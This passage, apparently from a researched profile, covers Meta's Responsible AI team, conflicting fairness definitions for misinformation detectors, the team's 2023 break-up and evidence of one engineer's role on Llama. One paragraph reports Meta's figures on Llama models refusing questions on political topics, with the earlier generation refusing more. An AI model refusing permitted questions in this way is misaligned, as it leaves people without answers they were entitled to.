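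The same article describes two definitions of fairness that can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose users on one political side post 100 false stories and users on the other post 50, and a detector catches 80 percent of each. It flags 80 stories from the first side and 40 from the second. The Responsible AI team's guidelines treated such a result as fair, because the detector was responding to what people had posted. Hao reports that members of Facebook's policy team, under Joel Kaplan, took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. The detector fails that standard whenever conservatives post more of the false stories, and one way to make it pass is to let more of their false stories through.

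A former researcher told Hao that the policy team had once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such behaviour and declined to discuss model retraining on the record. Many of the incidents Hao describes came before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, and Kaplan never used it, according to a correction to the article, so the incidents are better evidence about pressures inside the company than about the tool.

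### The break-up and Arcaute's later role

Meta split up the Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members were to join the group building generative AI products, and others were to work on the company's AI infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, which cites a report by The Information based on an internal post. The work had already been moving toward generative AI. Canton's talk two months earlier was mostly about the safety of Llama 2, one of Meta's language models. Alao, who had left for Google, later returned to lead Meta's trust and safety work on generative AI, including the Llama models, according to AI Council's *Rachad Alao*.

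Some of Meta's later testing compares political viewpoints. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material about the models Meta released in April 2025, includes Meta's report that Llama 4 refused fewer questions on debated political and social topics than the previous generation, and refused more evenly across viewpoints. This resembles Fairness Flow's comparison of error rates between groups, with viewpoints in place of ages or genders. Changes to a product's instructions or safety filters could make the version people use behave differently.

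Arcaute is listed as a contributor to two generations of Llama. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), Meta's own account of Llama 3, lists him among the contributors, who each worked on the project for at least a fifth of its duration. Canton and Kloumann are listed as core contributors, who worked on it for at least two-thirds. The paper doesn't give individual tasks, so Arcaute could have worked on safety, data or something else. It is still the firmest evidence of what he did at Meta, because the company published it and it names him. *The Llama 4 Herd* also lists him without a role, but it is weaker evidence because it is not a Meta publication.

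It is less clear whether he still works there. The Org lists a current post at Meta but adds the note "This person is not in the org chart". The note probably refers to the directory's own chart of Meta, in which case it is almost no evidence about his employment. WiDS Worldwide's committee page is more useful. It is undated, but it includes Louvere Walker-Hannon, whose appointment the organisation announced in October 2025 (*Celebrating Louvere Walker-Hannon*, 2025), so it was updated around then or later. It still listed Arcaute as director of engineering for Responsible AI at Meta. However, whoever added Walker-Hannon may not have checked the other members' titles, and Meta had broken up its central Responsible AI team two years before. He was probably still at Meta in late 2025, but the exact title may be out of date.
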